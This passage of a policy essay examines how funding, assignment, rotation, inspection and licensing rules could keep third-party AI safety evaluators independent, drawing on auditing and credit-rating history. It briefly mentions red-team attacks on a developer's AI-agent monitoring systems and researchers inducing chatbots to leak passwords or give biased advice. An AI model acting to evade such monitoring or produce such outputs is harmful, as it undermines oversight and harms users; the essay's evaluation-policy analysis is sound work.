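The findings can't show how many others stayed private. If a developer can veto publication, only the reviews it did not block are published, and the veto can affect a draft even if the developer never uses it. Criticisms also differ in how much they harm the developer. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Anthropic had good reason to welcome those findings, because it could fix the weaknesses. It can tolerate a complaint about weak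 reasoning almost as easily if the evaluator still agrees that the risk is low.

Finding a finished model too dangerous to release would test the relationship between evaluator and developer much more, because the developer could lose months of revenue and a rival could get ahead. Neither METR nor Anthropic faced that situation in METR's published reviews of Anthropic in October and November.

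## Which funding and licensing rules would protect independence, and at what cost?

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors will start out in much the same position as the bond raters and pollution auditors who skewed their reports.

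Each of the main remedies blocks some of the routes to capture and leaves others open.

| Remedy | What it mainly closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment by the client | Control of information; influence over the pool's rules | Companies may pay too little or leave |
| Assignment by a neutral body | The client's choice of checker | Control of information; shared outlook | Poorer matches between evaluators and systems |
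| Rotation | Long familiarity with one client | Payment; job moves | Lost knowledge of the client's systems |
| Cooling-off periods | Job moves | Payment; friendships | Fewer people willing or able to evaluate |
| Public inspection of auditors | Nothing outright, but shading becomes riskier | Choice and payment by the client | Fixed costs, which hurt small firms most |
| Government evaluators | Fees from developers | Political pressure; hiring from developers | Public money and scarce staff |
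| Legal protection for outside researchers | The need for the developer's permission | Control of information about unreleased models | Possible cover for attackers |

### Pooling the money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund, with input from industry and civil society.

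For example, each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. Even the smaller contribution would pay for at least 16 of the limited assessments that Brundage and colleagues priced at up to $600,000 each. But it would cover only a small part of the cost of keeping evaluators inside a company all year. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture.

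A developer that rents most of its computing power could also owe very little under the formula, however dangerous its models were, because capital spending covers what a company builds or buys. A levy on the computing power used to train and run models would probably reflect the risk more closely.

Pooled funding frees an evaluator from the fear of losing one client's fees, but the pool's managers can come to fear losing a contributor. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million and one leaves after a harsh report. The fund loses a fifth of its income, and its managers have a reason to pick gentler assessors next year. Compulsory payments would prevent this. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, gets most of its money from a fee that listed companies above a certain size must pay in proportion to their market value, so no company can cut the regulator's budget by refusing to pay. AI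 developers would presumably pay such a fee only if the law required it.

The source of the first money matters because founders tend to write the rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) largely leaves developers to decide when outside assessment is appropriate. A fund that took the same approach could pay independent assessors to answer only the questions that developers want answered. The Forum could still provide the money if it had no say over the nonprofit's board, the choice of assessors or the scope of their work.

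### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits.

| Question | Clearinghouse | AI Assessment Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developers that opt in | Mainly the top developers, with first money from the Frontier Model Forum and perhaps some philanthropy |
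| Who governs the money? | A body under federal oversight | An independent nonprofit |
| Who may evaluate? | Auditors that pass a formal accreditation | Assessors with, for example, a record of attacking models to find flaws and good internal security |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The clearinghouse | The fund |

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings. Under an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker, a board would have chosen which agency gave each new structured security its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not adopt the system. The best evidence for neutral assignment is therefore still the Gujarat experiment, which combined it with three other reforms.

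Garcia and Siegel Singh favor private AI auditing partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of these, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to remove members of independent commissions. But a president who could pressure an agency that audited AI could also pressure one that assigned private auditors. Officials might then assign lenient auditors to companies they favored and hostile ones to others. A public lottery among qualified auditors would limit this, because neither officials nor developers could choose the auditor.

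A lottery needs enough eligible evaluators, though. If only three organizations can test what a model knows about dangerous viruses, and the developer may reject two of them on security grounds, the developer has effectively picked the third. The clearinghouse could require written reasons for a rejection and have an outside security expert judge them. It would also have to accept some bad matches, since the evaluator drawn might know less about the system than the one a well-meaning developer would have hired.

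Having a clearinghouse assign auditors closes one route to capture, but only for developers that take part. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, hire its own auditor and still announce that it had passed an independent audit. The clearinghouse would work better if the law required audits and accepted only those done by auditors the clearinghouse had assigned. Illinois already requires audits but lets developers choose their auditors.

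### Who sees the results?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still send its findings only to that developer. Koivula and Tlaie ask for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and for penalties on companies that retaliate, but they don't say who would receive the finished reports. The clearinghouse's four main recommendations concern oversight, accreditation, funding and assignment, and none would by itself make reports public.

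The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is more demanding on this point. It asks that evaluators working inside a developer keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Under its conditions, evaluators should not be owned or governed by developers, take payment that depends on their findings, or have other significant business with developers. Accenture's use of Claude Code would at least raise a question under the last condition.

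Editorial control is worth less if the evaluator never saw the important documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* addresses access more directly than any funding proposal does. It recommends giving evaluators access like an employee's so they can assess at least three things: how the developer monitors its AI agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

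When evaluators work alongside a developer's staff every day, the staff will find it harder to hide things from them, but the evaluators will also find it easier to like the staff. Embedded evaluators' work and social lives increasingly depend on the same company, so a good funding rule may matter more for them than for a group that visits for ten days.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly built system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people. Both proposals could have these flaws even if nobody interfered with the evaluators.

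The Assessment Fund would approve a set of evaluation methods that could change over time. If changes were slow, assessors could miss a new kind of risk because no approved method covered it. A fund started by frontier developers might also concentrate on catastrophic misuse and pay for little work on other harms, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. Seats for civil society would help only if their holders could commission assessments, since advice is easy to ignore. If the fund did not publish reports, a developer could use its association with the fund to reassure people who did not know what the assessors had found.

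Funding rules also do nothing to improve the tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) notes that assessors still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and that experts hardly agree on the key risks.

### Rotation, cooling-off and a small pool of experts

Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors leave a company after a set period, as auditors must in Britain. Large British companies generally have to put their audit out to tender every ten years and change firms after twenty. In the United States, the partner in charge of an audit must change every five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely.

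Rotation limits how close an evaluator and a client can become. It also makes it riskier to slant findings in a client's favor, since the next evaluator may discover what the last one let through. But an auditor who must leave one client still wants to please the next. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row with the same plant, and many invented readings anyway.

Rotating evaluation organizations would lose a lot of knowledge about how frontier developers work. METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic for one assessment, and some of that effort must have gone into learning how the company works. If only a handful of organizations take turns, each will return to the same developer fairly soon. Changing the lead evaluator every few years and having a second team repeat part of the work would keep more of the knowledge than full rotation.

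Job moves need a different remedy. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. The firm would lose the audit, so it has a reason to discourage such moves. But in a field with few evaluators, the same rule would let a developer get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring a member of its team. AI evaluators would be safer with a rule that made the individual wait before joining the developer.

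Evaluation organizations in California can't easily impose that wait, because the state voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. A law could impose it, as early drafts of AB 1405 would have. The cost would fall on people who could earn far more at a developer, and some might never become evaluators if they would later have to wait a year to take such a job. A pool could pay them while they waited. Paying five people a year $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million, which a $50 million fund could afford much more easily than a small nonprofit could.

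AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, relies partly on checking for and disclosing evaluators' conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

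Most of these gaps are fairly easy to close in the standard's text, which could cover relatives' shares, donors' investments and any job offer from the past year. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. No conflict-of-interest form can deal with that hope, because it comes from the developer's power to choose its evaluators, and this is the strongest argument for neutral assignment.

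Strict separation is hard for an evaluator with few clients. Accounting bodies have treated a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15 percent, and ten to avoid exceeding 10 percent. If its only clients were the six companies named in the December accord, each would supply about 17 percent. Only a firm with a lot of other business could meet the limit, so the rule would favor accountancy and consulting firms, which have more chances to sell other services to the same developer.

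A strict ban on former employees would also exclude many of the people who know how these systems work. That pool has been small from the start. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed only six outside organizations publicly known to be evaluating such risks in September 2023, though the list may be incomplete. Many experts also hold private-company shares that they can't sell at short notice.

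Independence rules can be stricter for lead evaluators than for the people who assist them. A lead evaluator should own no shares in the developer and should not have worked there recently. A former employee could still explain how the training system works or run one narrow test, provided that a lead without such ties supervises and the report discloses the connection. This is a compromise, because the specialist may know more than the lead and could slant the work without the lead noticing. It is easier to defend if a second team checks the specialist's part.

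### What inspection changed in accounting

American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but since the early 2000s the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected a selection of each audit firm's work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Auditors still fear losing clients, but inspections make it more likely that someone will catch a report softened to please one.

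*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign auditors that inspectors could reach with those whose governments refused to let them in. Both groups audited companies listed in the United States and fell under the same regime. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

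This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection changes auditors' behavior. It is less certain that the audits became more accurate, because auditors can issue excessive warnings and signs of manipulation are indirect. Countries that kept inspectors out may also have changed in other ways over the same period.

Investors apparently noticed the new regime. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that inspections reached at different times and found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news afterward. This shows only that investors trusted the figures more, so it measures legitimacy better than competence. Lamoreaux's results suggest that investors had some reason for this greater trust.

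Two decades of PCAOB inspections have not made poor audit work rare. In 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure overstates the rate across all audits, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong.

Inspections created a new concern, that inspectors would take jobs at the firms they inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Its staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. An AI inspectorate would have to hire from an even smaller group of experts.

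Closer oversight also drove firms out. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market for listed companies after the 2002 law that created the PCAOB. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients got more rigorous audits from the firms that replaced them. AI evaluation has far fewer organizations than accounting, so it could less easily absorb such losses, and the organizations least able to afford compliance staff may include the best testers.

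Public inspectors of AI evaluators would also need records of the evaluators' work. An inspector can use an accountant's files to retrace an audit months later. If a developer restricts its auditor's notes and copies, as Illinois allows, the auditor may have little to show an inspector. Any law that sets up inspections should let inspectors see the same material the auditor saw, in the same place, or require the developer to preserve it.

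### Government evaluators

Governments could avoid fees by doing the evaluations themselves. They have a clear advantage when evaluators need classified knowledge, for example to check whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, or when the material is too dangerous to show to many private firms. A government can also give its evaluators a legal right of entry, although Britain has not.

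Public testers with no fees to protect have also missed important problems. According to *Outsider Oversight*, the American standards agency, NIST, tested commercial facial recognition for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this after outside researchers had shown large differences, and it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

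Staff shortages limit public evaluators too. Among the audit systems that *Outsider Oversight* surveys, public inspections appear more likely than private audits to begin with a complaint or a sign of risk, because agencies can't inspect everyone. This is a reasonable way to oversee thousands of nursing homes, but it suits frontier AI less well because the first complaint might follow a disaster. A well-funded agency could instead examine every frontier developer regularly, since there are so few.

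Government evaluators are likely to face the most political pressure when the same ministers promote the industry and control the evaluators' budget. Fixed budgets and a right to publish would give the evaluators some protection, but would also make them harder to correct if they did the job badly.

### Researchers who work without permission

Outside researchers can study a released model without the developer choosing them, paying them or approving what they write. At the 2024 workshop on outside evaluations, many speakers wanted "safe harbors", promises in law or in companies' terms that researchers who follow certain rules won't be sued or lose their accounts. According to Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover security testing but need to explicitly cover testing for other problems, such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

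A researcher who gets a chatbot to leak passwords may therefore have more protection than one who gets it to give worse medical advice to women. The second researcher may have to create many accounts, submit thousands of prompts and try to produce answers that the developer's terms forbid. The developer's systems may not distinguish this from abuse.

The main drawback of a safe harbor is that someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Reasonable conditions would limit this danger without giving the developer a veto. They could require researchers to register their tests with an independent body, avoid other people's data, keep dangerous outputs private and report serious flaws before publishing. The developer would have a deadline to respond, after which the researcher could publish whatever was safe to disclose.

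Somebody also has to receive the reports. At the workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said his own process was little more than writing a paper and putting it online, because it was often unclear whom to tell. A flaw in one model can affect every company that builds on that model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws, modeled on the one for software, that includes a process for settling disputes about whether something is a flaw.

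Consumer Reports (2023) asked policymakers to empower public interest researchers as a complement to hired auditors, who may not always be impartial. It added that these researchers often explain results in ways the public can use. However, they can't replace auditors, because legal protection doesn't give them access to unreleased models or a developer's records.

### What a license buys

With licensing, regulators could take away an evaluator's right to work for hiding a dangerous result, which is a far stronger threat than removal from a voluntary register. Licensing rules can also set a minimum standard of competence and require insurance, so that an injured person has someone to sue.

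Research on other occupations only partly supports the claim that licensing improves the work. The Obama administration's 2015 review, *Occupational Licensing*, found that stricter licensing usually raised prices, while most studies did not find that it improved quality or safety. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, though dental care in those states was more expensive and dentists earned more.

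Midwives are an important exception. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Mortality* (Anderson et al., 2020) studied American laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring midwives to have a license reduced mothers' deaths by roughly 7 percent. Licensing probably helped more here because many midwives at the start of the period lacked simple, lifesaving skills that an examiner could check, such as keeping their hands and instruments clean. The dentists in the later study had all been to dental school, so stricter rules had less to add.

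AI evaluators are only partly like the midwives. Examiners could check whether an evaluator keeps proper records, discloses its funding, protects secret files and knows how to calculate uncertainty. A license that tested these things might well prevent bad work. But examiners don't yet have an equally simple test of whether someone can find a hidden ability in a frontier model, and licensing evaluators as if such a test existed would mostly raise prices.

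### The officially recognized rating agencies

Official recognition can also protect the organizations that already have it from competition. In 1975 the SEC began to let securities firms hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. To stop firms from relying on worthless ratings, it accepted only those from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch received this status at once.

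The SEC did not publish clear criteria for other agencies to qualify. A new agency needed national recognition to get the status, but without the status it had trouble winning recognition, because many investors wanted ratings that regulators would accept. The SEC admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the total back to three by the end of 2000. All three rated Enron's debt a safe investment until four days before the company went bankrupt.

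In 2006 Congress required the SEC to use published criteria and to act on applications for recognition within 90 days. The number of recognized rating agencies rose to about ten, but the original three still account for more than 90 percent of outstanding ratings. Making recognition easier to get had little effect once contracts and investors' habits had formed around the incumbents.

More competition might not have fixed credit ratings, since they became less informative where Fitch gained market share. Guaranteed demand probably did more harm, because an agency has less reason to be accurate when a rule makes its ratings valuable whether or not they are right. A law that accepted only a licensed evaluator's report could weaken the evaluator's incentives in the same way, particularly if the report also protected the developer in court. California dropped that protection from SB 813.

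Anyone who licenses AI evaluators could at least avoid the SEC's early mistakes. The licensing body could publish its criteria, decide applications by a deadline and license small specialists to do one kind of test. Licenses could expire after a few years unless the holder performed well on fresh tests with planted flaws. In Europe, the think tank interface wants outside assessment by default. It would allow an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It also wants a clear accreditation scheme to help the market grow. The default would give new evaluators a reason to enter, but only if they could wait as long as accreditation took.

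### Licensed auditors and unlicensed critics

The main argument for open entry is that insiders have overlooked problems, as NIST did with facial recognition. New methods also tend to come from people who have not yet learned which tests are normal. If only licensed evaluators could examine AI systems, a regulator would have to approve a new method before anyone could show that it was needed.

One weakness of open entry is that anyone could sell a cheap, favorable audit, and a developer could choose among them. Another is that companies can use their critics' names to gain credibility. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its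 photographs.

*Outsider Oversight*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, was an early attempt to keep the benefits of both. It treats professional standards and accreditation as one of five parts of an audit system. The others are the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, and what has to happen after the audit. Raji and colleagues also criticize laws that open company data only to a narrow group, such as academics, because journalists, civil society groups and specialized law firms have found serious problems too.

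One practical way to combine the two is to require a license to sign mandatory audits and leave the rest of evaluation open. Only a licensed firm could certify to a regulator that a developer had met its legal duties. Anyone could still test a released model, publish the results and sell research, as long as they didn't call it a certified audit. The licensed auditor would have to read credible outside findings and explain in its report why it accepted or rejected them. California's registry already reserves only compliance audits for registered auditors, but it doesn't require them to consider outside findings.

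Liability should also differ between the two groups. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, suggests that independent evaluation may depend both on exposing some people to liability, perhaps including auditors, and on protecting others from it. It is fair to hold licensed auditors liable for careless work because they are paid to tell the public that it can rely on something. This reason does not apply to unpaid researchers who report flaws in good faith, since they have not given the public that assurance.

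Too much liability would make even licensed auditors less useful. One commenter told NTIA that auditors who could face lawsuits would favor narrow yes-or-no questions. An auditor can defend the statement that a developer ran every test in its safety plan, but would take a much greater risk by writing that the plan omitted the model's most dangerous capability, which is what the public most needs to know. Capping damages and protecting opinions that auditors explain and mark as uncertain would give them less reason to withhold such findings.
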